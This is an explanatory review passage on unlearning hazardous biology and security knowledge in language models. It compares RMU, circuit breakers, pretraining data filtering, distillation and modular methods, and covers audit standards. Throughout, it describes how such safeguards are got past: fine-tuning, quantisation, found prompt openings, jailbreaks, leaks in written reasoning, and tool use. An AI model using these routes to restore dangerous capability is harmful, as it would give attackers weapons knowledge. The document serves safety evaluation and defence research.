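Suppose an unlearned model scores 60% on a test of hazardous biology after an attacker fine-tunes it on biology papers. To find out how much of that score comes from the papers, a tester can fine-tune a never-exposed baseline in the same way. This baseline is a comparable model whose developers left the dangerous material out of its training data. If it reaches only 35%, the 25-point difference is good evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of its hazardous knowledge. If both models reach 60%, the attack provides no evidence of hidden knowledge.

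A model that never learned the material should otherwise differ as little as possible from the model it is compared with. In a 2025 experiment on removing weapons-related text, Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. It drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Training a second model from scratch takes far more compute than unlearning, and most published baselines are small models.

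### Ignorant models write nonsense too

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from educational web pages and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on the rest. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker instead of deleting whole documents.

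The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. When asked common health questions, they sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer". Other answers fell into loops, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A model that never learned a subject can therefore produce repetitive nonsense too, so such output doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is hidden or removed.

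Linear probes on the filtered models' activations distinguished medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well as probes on an unfiltered model did. But the probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Detecting a dangerous topic in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything about it.

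### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. The models in the second group are the largest built for this kind of test that were never exposed to the hazardous material.

Their filter had two stages. In the first, another language model listed key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a simple search flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The other 92% or so of documents passed through. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text identified which flagged documents to remove. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

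O'Brien and colleagues compared two strengths of filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models repeated some data to make up for the missing documents. The researchers chose this length because it was enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

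The researchers didn't trust the standard WMDP score as a measure of ignorance, because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore used two stricter versions. The first removed the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, leaving 868. The second had 1,076 questions and showed the model no options. They scored it by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer.

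The filtered models scored at chance on the version without options. On the multiple-choice version, they did much worse than the unfiltered model but better than an unfiltered model with circuit breakers. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The model with the knowledge probably scored lower than models without it because scrambling also disrupts how it processes the question. A model that never learned the material can still process the options and use whatever cues remain. If this explanation is right, a score below that of a never-exposed baseline is a sign of interference rather than especially thorough forgetting.

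In their main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology papers for two full passes, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice training small add-on sets of weights. The filtered models resisted the attack better than every other model, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold advantage over earlier defences. Those defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

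A second run used Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The models with circuit breakers quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models didn't improve at all. General encyclopedia text teaches very little about that subject, so this is strong evidence that circuit breakers had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning it.

Filtering did worse against some attacks that don't change the weights. Putting 16 solved questions in the prompt, or adding a learned disturbance to the activations, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. The disturbance didn't help when the questions had no answer options, so it may have made the models better at exploiting cues without giving them any facts. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to both attacks, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

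The two defences also differ when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned. Models with circuit breakers did badly even with the abstract, whether or not their training data had been filtered. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, all the defences failed.

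*Deep Ignorance* covers only one field, and its models were not trained to follow instructions. Filtering training data may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or agree to help with a crime, but can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it.

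### The shape of the learning curve

A model that never learned a subject has to pick it up from one text after another, so its errors should fall gradually during fine-tuning. If the knowledge was only hidden, the errors should drop abruptly, because a little training is enough to undo whatever was hiding it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this in models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model on biology articles until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. A model treated with RMU reached that level in 50 steps, using 13 million tokens of biology. One that had been trained without the biology articles took 325 steps and 85 million tokens. One trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well took 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

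Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The filtered models needed training on 62% to 67% as much biology, which looks like learning the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than 10%.

Rathi and Radford saw the same difference in shape when they fine-tuned their models on medical papers. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so at first it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. But its errors dropped almost immediately. To match an ordinary model, the model trained with blanked-out medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, while a model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

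*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered data, so the scrambling had little knowledge to hide. As the model trained on medical papers, its errors on medical text again fell steeply at first, but then approached those of the filtered model without RMU. At about one billion weights, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an ordinary model, and adding RMU raised this only to 150,000. The steep fall is probably the training undoing RMU's scrambling. If so, the error level where the curve flattens is a better guide to what the model knows than the size of the fall.

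These figures are hundreds of times smaller than the Wikipedia figures, although both describe filtered models catching up with unfiltered ones. Part of the reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages and tested them on research papers. A model can get much better at predicting papers by learning how they are written, even if it learns little medicine. No fixed number of tokens separates ignorance from hidden knowledge, so each test needs its own baseline.

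A model can also learn the material more slowly than one that never saw it. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, trains on filtered data but adds one step of gradient ascent every 50 steps on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. Their largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Missing knowledge can hardly explain that difference, because the model trained with filtering alone had never seen those documents. Learning speed therefore also depends on how hard a model is to teach, and a developer can train for that directly.

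Multiple-choice scores may also rise without a model learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on biology papers rewritten to be full of false claims, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The papers were supposed to contain no correct answers, so the researchers suspect that training on them made the models better at using cues in the questions. Without a baseline model that had never seen the material, a tester could have mistaken such a rise for returning knowledge. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others also helps testers judge whether knowledge has returned.

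### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

An unlearned model might imitate one that never saw the material so well that no prompt would reveal a difference. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether such imitation is enough to remove the knowledge in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a baseline model on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same output as the baseline in both languages.

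The measure of how far apart two models are at a given token is

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the baseline gives to a possible next token, q is the probability that the other model gives to it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If there are only two possible tokens and the baseline gives each 0.5, a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.51. D is zero only when all the probabilities match. Training brought it close to zero, so the bilingual model behaved almost exactly as if it had never seen Korean.

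When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the imitating model relearned the language much faster than the baseline learned it. They got the same result with arithmetic models that had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So even nearly perfect imitation of the outputs of a model that never learned the material doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

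But when they trained a network with random weights to match the same baseline, it learned Korean about as slowly as the baseline did. It had started out knowing nothing, and the baseline's outputs contained no Korean for it to learn. This suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer first hides the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then uses distillation, which means training a fresh model to match the unlearned model's probabilities for each next token. Because the fresh model learns from those outputs, knowledge that never affects them should not carry over.

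Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. Distillation made all three much harder to undo, and some of the distilled models relearned almost as slowly as one trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, perhaps because it had worked less well before distillation. At that stage, the RMU model got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt model.

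The main drawback of distillation is the cost of training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights, then repairs it by distillation. Each weight of the damaged model is

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

The weights don't change when α is 0, and nothing of the old model is left when α and β are both 1. For example, if α is 0.6, β is 0.1, the old weight is 2 and the random number is 1, the new weight is 0.86. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

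UNDO was less impressive on real hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small public model, after unlearning with either RMU or MaxEnt. They shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. This made the model resist relearning better than unlearning alone did, on biology and computer security, under seven kinds of attack. However, its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute these weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer with more text and computing could test that explanation.

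### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Removing knowledge is difficult partly because training spreads it over weights that also serve other purposes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling where training stores the knowledge. The developer reserves part of the network for the dangerous subject, sets up training so that texts on that subject mainly change the reserved part, and deletes that part when training ends.

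Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, changes how training adjusts the weights. In a toy model with a general weight a and a reserved weight b, a text about viruses might normally raise a by 0.3 and b by 0.2. Masking cancels the change to a, so only b rises. For a text known to be harmless, the model runs with b set to zero, so it learns to work without b. Texts with uncertain labels change both weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets b to zero.

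In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in each feed-forward block for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, the same as the more strictly filtered model and seven times as many tokens as the RMU model. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, which was not trained on articles about those subjects. However, the method slowed learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting about 5–6% of the training computation.

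Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens with no masking. After deletion, its Spanish was only about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unmasked amount. With filtering, the model learns from everything the filter misses.

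This is probably because once the reserved weights have begun to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But all of them are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They couldn't use WMDP because models this small would do poorly on it anyway.

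*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called GRAM, which gives each dangerous subject its own removable module. One training run can then produce a model with virology for approved laboratories and a model without it for everyone else. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject. When they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, GRAM held up about as well as filtering, while most of the effect of MaxEnt disappeared. Producing the same five models by filtering would take five training runs.

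When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM limited the models' knowledge of the removed subjects better than filtering did. On those subjects, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM models did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production models.

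These methods have to begin before the model learns the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried masking on a model that already had hazardous knowledge, by adding removable parts and training only those on the dangerous text. The model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the new parts were deleted. Masking had kept new knowledge out of the original weights but had not removed what was already there. The full method adds training to move existing knowledge into the removable parts, followed by a step to remove what remains.

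### Larger models and leaky filters

Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford report that an ordinary model needs only a 7,000th of the computing to predict medical text as well as their largest model with blanked-out medical tokens. When they removed whole documents instead, the ordinary model needed about a 30th. Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. The largest models in these 2026 studies are smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and far smaller than leading commercial models.

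The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned during training, not how hard it would be to teach afterwards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data. They also trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, leaving out viral proteins, and then restored the lost abilities by fine-tuning on those proteins. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 even at 3 billion weights.

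A baseline model that was never meant to see the material can also learn some of it if the filter misses examples. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, even though its developers had meant to train it only on English. Rathi and Radford found that when a filter makes few mistakes, even a small increase in its error rate makes it much less effective. They also warn that the trend with size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

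A filter that catches more of the dangerous text also removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the *Deep Ignorance* filter when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. A baseline model that has missed so much ordinary biology may do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to the hazardous facts. An unlearned model could then seem, by comparison, to have kept more dangerous knowledge than it has.

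Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from working things out from the permitted text. Roland and colleagues trained a model on a collection of children's stories after removing three topics. It still predicted stories on one of those topics as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. Most of what a model needs to predict a story is the same whatever the topic.

The same thing happens in a more worrying field. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well protein models predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those that had never trained on viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models, though the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. At the largest size, filtering clearly worsened predictions only for retroviruses, and it made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.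 A tester who took accurate predictions about influenza as proof of hidden knowledge would be wrong about a model that had never trained on viral proteins.

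## Is a hidden capability safe enough if nobody can reach it?

Someone who wants help with a weapon can use only what they get out of a model. If nobody can get the knowledge out, it makes no practical difference whether the weights still hold it. Deeb and Roger grant that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge, because a model could in principle withstand all jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) with its knowledge still intact in the weights.

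Li and colleagues designed RMU with this kind of protection in mind, for companies that keep their weights private. One of RMU's developers said so in reply to the informal 2024 investigation that had found the method shallow. The developer welcomed the finding but explained that the paper was mostly about customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service, where the company can still change the model after the fine-tuning.

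Hiding a capability with RMU also takes only a short run, while filtering the data means training a whole model from scratch. Even an imperfect defence can be useful. Dang and colleagues credit RMU with "increasing the attacker's cost". An attacker who needs a week of skilled work instead of a single question may give up, or the company may notice the attempts.

Companies can combine scrambling with filters that screen requests. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in ten and scrambling also fails on one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in a hundred gets past both. But scrambling starts when the model recognises a dangerous topic, and a filter looks for much the same thing, so a request disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other. In the worst case, one in ten still gets through.

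Deeb and Roger's main reply to the case for hiding is that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks, because nobody can try every prompt. The claim that nobody can reach the knowledge is a prediction about every future attacker, and a single new technique can prove it wrong. How risky that prediction is depends on what people can do to the model.

### People who can only send text

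Most chatbot users mean no harm, but Deeb and Roger list ordinary use as a separate threat because a model might reveal unlearned information by accident. Asking direct questions is a fair test of this, and scrambled models usually answer them with nonsense. Scrambling should also stop people who give up after a jailbreak or two.

Hiding a capability is a much weaker protection against people who persist. Nasr and colleagues got circuit-broken models to comply with every harmful request they tried by changing only the prompt, and human testers got past RMU through conversation. Łucki and colleagues needed a model's weights to find the prompt opening that restored much of its accuracy, but once someone has found such an opening, others can copy it. Keeping the weights private therefore gives some protection, because attackers lack the gradients that guide a search, and the company can watch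 for suspicious requests, close accounts and retrain the model when a successful prompt becomes known.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also leak knowledge in that reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The models' final answers to WMDP questions became much less accurate, as intended. But when another language model graded their reasoning on these questions, 19.7% of the samples added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. That figure may overstate the leak, since a model without the knowledge could also reject an implausible option. Making the models skip their reasoning, or discouraging words such as "wait", was not enough to stop the leak.

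A company could show users only the final answer, but it would then be relying on another layer of hiding. If users can see only the model's text, scrambling is worth having as long as the company expects some determined users to get through and has other defences for when they do.

### Customers who can fine-tune a copy

The order of the steps matters most in a fine-tuning service, because customers who fine-tune a model that the company has scrambled only once, beforehand, can undo the scrambling without meaning to. Ten harmless biology papers were enough in one experiment, and school mathematics problems in another. Inspecting the customers' examples wouldn't prevent this, because they contain nothing dangerous.

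Li and colleagues propose scrambling each copy after the customer has finished training it. A tutoring firm could then fine-tune a model on mathematics and use a copy that still writes gibberish about viruses. The firm never holds the weights, so it can interact with the finished copy only through text.

This arrangement is sensible, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether a customer could prepare a copy so that later scrambling fails. The company would also need to recheck every copy, because a setting that works on one model may not work on a version trained differently.

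Applying RMU to fine-tuned models may also hurt honest customers. If a vaccine laboratory fine-tuned a model on virology papers and the company then applied RMU, the laboratory would probably lose much of the benefit, because RMU damages even textbook knowledge of virology. The company would have to exempt the laboratory or give it a poor product.

### Anyone who has the weights

Li and colleagues also tried to undo their own defence. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the hacking texts that RMU had targeted, and its computer security score recovered. They write that people who download a model can "trivially" put unlearned information back. They still claim that unlearning stops people from misusing open models "out of the box".

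That benefit may not last long, because only one person has to undo the defence and publish the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

Their own work at OpenAI shows how a developer can plan for this. Before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they rewarded a near-final version for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, without losing its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises, to imitate an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing.

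OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. This part of the decision therefore depended on what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals. The same test makes sense for a model trained to answer with gibberish, although OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already get. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well. Similarly, hiding knowledge in one model achieves little if people can download another where it isn't hidden.

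Users can restore hidden knowledge by accident. A hobbyist might round a model's weights to 4 bits to run it on a laptop, or a school might fine-tune it on mathematics problems. Either change can bring back much of what RMU hid, and the user would have no reason to check for it. If they shared the modified model, they could pass on the dangerous knowledge without realizing it was there.

If a thief steals a company's weights, the company faces all the same problems. If it also keeps an undefended version for approved customers, the thief might take that one instead. Then even completely removing the capability from the public version would offer no protection.

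Hiding knowledge could still be good enough for downloadable weights if recovering it were as hard as teaching the model the subject from scratch. An attacker with suitable texts can always teach it, so removing the knowledge would not hinder that attacker any more than hiding it. RMU falls far short of this standard. In the experiment on Wikipedia articles, restoring an RMU model's knowledge of biology took about a seventh as much text as teaching it to a filtered model. With today's scrambling defences, a developer who publishes a model's weights should assume that some people will recover whatever the model hides.

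### What gibberish costs legitimate users

The losses in virology and computer security also occurred in models larger than Zephyr. The table shows accuracy on related MMLU subjects before and after RMU for the two that Li and colleagues tested.

| MMLU subject | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57.2 → 22.3% | 50.0 → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 84.0 → 46.0% | 80.0 → 58.0% |
| College biology | 88.9 → 84.0% | 82.6 → 81.3% |

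RMU left most college biology intact but removed much of what virology students and network administrators would want to know. The damage can spread further. When Doshi and Stickland used RMU to make a Llama model forget biology, its accuracy on the MMLU questions they grouped as "Other" fell from 64.1% to 54.6%.

Li and colleagues worry most about computer security, where defenders need nearly the same knowledge as attackers. In biology, they think developers can remove some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, without much harm to work on countermeasures. They propose giving the scrambled model to the general public and the original to approved virologists, security professionals and safety testers. The company would then have to verify who these people are and what they intend to do, and a student or a small clinic might never be approved.

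Scrambling can also spoil answers on unrelated subjects. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, a term common in RMU's forget set. The change reduced the RMU model's accuracy by 19.0% compared with the original model. The average reduction was 43.3% for methods based on NPO and DPO, so the problem isn't limited to models that write gibberish.

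A developer who ran only ordinary benchmarks would have missed what happens when a history question mentions a virus. On eight tests of abilities such as truthfulness, common sense and school science, the RMU model never scored more than 0.8 points below the original.

Dang and colleagues found that a longer target vector makes the problem worse, so stronger scrambling also lowers accuracy on harmless questions. To reduce this damage, they add a little random noise to the activations that the model has to match on the retain set, which trains it to tolerate small disturbances. The noise recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and about four-fifths for Adaptive RMU.

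Unlearning can do more damage to reasoning models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RMU significantly reduced accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions, and NPO reduced it to zero. Their own method, R²MU, also scrambles the written reasoning and trains the model on worked examples to preserve its ability to reason. According to *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, R²MU still does severe damage and often leaves a model repeating "wait" or "thinking".

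Even when the model scrambles the right topic, gibberish is a bad way to refuse. A nurse who asks about an infection and gets nonsense can't tell whether the question broke a rule or the software failed. With a refusal, the nurse would at least know to look elsewhere. A company can detect the scrambling and show a refusal instead, as the developers of circuit breakers suggested. But scrambling can also produce fluent wrong answers, which are worse because the nurse has no sign that anything is wrong.

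### When a model can find or work out what it lacks

Removing facts from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using those facts when they come from somewhere else. Many models now work as agents, which can search the web, read documents and run programs. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects unlearning. They used NPO to make a small Qwen model forget facts about public figures, then measured how much of the correct answers' wording appeared in its replies.

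| Version of the model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 |

The unlearned model did better with tools than the original had done from memory. The result would have been much the same if NPO had erased the facts completely, because a search engine can supply them. But facts about celebrities are easy to find, while some hazardous knowledge isn't online or is hard to recognise.

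Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to look up the forgotten facts, penalising it for searching for them and rewarding normal use of tools on other subjects. This lowered its score with tools to 47.5. The facts were still online, so the training hid them in a new way, by changing the model's habits. Someone with the weights might be able to train those habits away.

An agent can also keep notes from earlier conversations. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a whole system as having forgotten information only if it doesn't recover it from its weights, stored memory or tools. Deleting the original note isn't enough if a summary or search index still contains the fact. In the paper's experiments, adding search lowered scores on both forgotten and retained facts, so tools don't always help. A small model may search badly or get distracted by what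 it finds.

The OpenAI tests used a more capable model and a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it worked on biology problems, because earlier work at the company had found that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. Afterward, the model was strong on written questions about biology but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Searching may therefore supply missing facts more readily than practical skill, although stronger models have appeared since.

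OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the model's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Giving a model less text on a subject therefore doesn't ensure that it won't learn the subject.

A model can rebuild some forgotten facts by reasoning, without any outside source. For example, a model that has forgotten where a novelist was born can still work it out if it knows that she and her brother came from the same town and that he was born in Lyon. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a set of tests for this kind of recovery, covering chains of inference and facts that survive under another name. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning to require that a model not reconstruct the forgotten information in its reasoning.

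That requirement is hard to meet for a science, because a model that can't deduce an arbitrary measurement it never saw may still deduce the consequences of general principles. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the principles too, along with much of the model's value to doctors and biologists.

Scrambling can also stop a model from using facts that it reads in a search result. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breakers interfered with the model's use of facts supplied in the prompt, while filtering didn't. A company that runs an agent on its own computers might therefore want to use filtering to keep the facts out of the weights and scrambling to interfere with the use of facts the agent gets from elsewhere. It could also restrict what the agent searches for. None of this would constrain someone who downloads the model, since that person chooses the tools and can undo the scrambling.

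### Unlearning or a strong form of refusal?

In the 2024 exchange about RMU's shallowness, the developer who defended its purpose was unsure whether to keep calling it unlearning, and "circuit breaking" seemed a better name. A scrambled model recognises a topic and then behaves differently, much as a refusing model does. Dang and colleagues go further in their work on harmless mentions, comparing unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They argue that words from the forget set become triggers and that current methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge".

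One researcher who had found RMU shallow still saw an important difference between its scrambling and refusal. Refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact model, so a prompt that fools the classifier gets a full answer. Scrambling interferes with the calculation that produces the answer, so getting past the refusal isn't enough. In the August 2026 comparison of unlearned models, removing one model's refusals didn't bring back its hazardous knowledge, which fits this view.

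That difference is a good reason to prefer scrambling to refusal alone when users can only send text. Like refusal, though, scrambling depends on recognising a topic and can leave the knowledge in the weights, so the difference is a weak reason to call the result unlearning. "A strong form of refusal" would describe it more accurately to people who buy or regulate these models. Deeb and Roger ask developers to state whether a method aims to remove information or only to make it harder to reach.

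## What evidence would show that a capability has been removed?

A developer who says that a model no longer has a dangerous capability could mean anything from "it doesn't answer when asked" to "its weights would give an attacker no head start in rebuilding the capability". The table orders these claims from easiest to hardest to test.

| Claim | What passing supports | What could still be hidden |
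|---|---|---|
| Silent under ordinary questions | People who ask directly won't get the answers | All of the knowledge, behind a refusal or noise |
| Silent under adaptive prompting | People who can only send text need a better method than the testers had | Knowledge that an untried prompt or a change inside the model would release |
| Silent after activation editing | No disturbance that these edits can cancel is hiding the knowledge | Knowledge behind disturbances at many layers, or behind changed weights |
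| Silent after unrelated fine-tuning | Ordinary further training is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident | Knowledge that returns only with longer training, other settings or related texts |
| No faster to retrain than a never-exposed model | Someone who retrains the model in this way gets no head start from its weights | Knowledge in a model that is hard to train, or that an attacker can reach another way |

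A model can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. The small locked model that Le, Tan and Williams-King built mostly withstood activation edits and fine-tuning, but the right password in the prompt unlocked it. An auditor therefore has to run all the tests and report each result separately. The auditor also has to check general ability alongside each test, because a model that has stopped working would pass all of them. In Che and colleagues' tests, the model that best resisted tampering could barely hold a conversation.

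An auditor could also look for signs of recognition in a model's activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, an interview technique that checks whether a suspect reacts differently to the one item on a list that only the culprit would recognise. The adapted test contrasts a model's activations for different possible answers, and can distinguish hidden from absent knowledge without a comparison model. It works only on models that haven't been trained to evade it. RMU wasn't designed to evade the test, but it overwrites the activations the test reads, so finding no sign of recognition in an RMU model would be weak evidence of removal.

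### Why failed attacks don't add up to a proof

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Che and colleagues point out. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. An attacker with access to the model's weights has even more options, because they can change billions of weights by any amount.

Testing randomly chosen prompts is not enough to show that a capability has been removed. If 300 such prompts all fail to elicit it, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such prompts work. But if one prompt in a million works, 300 random tries will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker with a good search method may find it and share it.

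Failed attacks are better evidence of removal when the same attacks have succeeded on a comparable model known to retain the capability behind a similar defence. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) applies this idea to audits of companies that delete customers' records from fine-tuned models. The audit has to give correct results on control models before anyone relies on it. One ready-made benchmark failed because it labelled texts by whether they were likely to have been in pretraining, while the audit was about texts added in fine-tuning. With better-matched comparison texts, the reference score moved to 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

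Auditors also need controls to catch false alarms. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, warns that some attacks can make a model produce strings it never learned. Auditors should therefore run the same attack on material the model can't know.

Testers should state in advance how extensively they will search for the capability. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, notes that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside teams have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) tests its new defence with 100 steps of fine-tuning, which provides little evidence that the defence would withstand an attacker who trains for 500.

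Whether fine-tuning recovers a capability depends on the training settings as well as the number of steps. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only one learning rate could have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

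Outside testers help because they have less reason to stop when an attack fails, and they may know attacks that the developer doesn't. They can do much more if the developer gives them the defended model itself, as Deeb and Roger recommend. They should score both the model's multiple-choice answers and its written answers, because scrambling can spoil either kind while leaving the other intact.

### An invented audit

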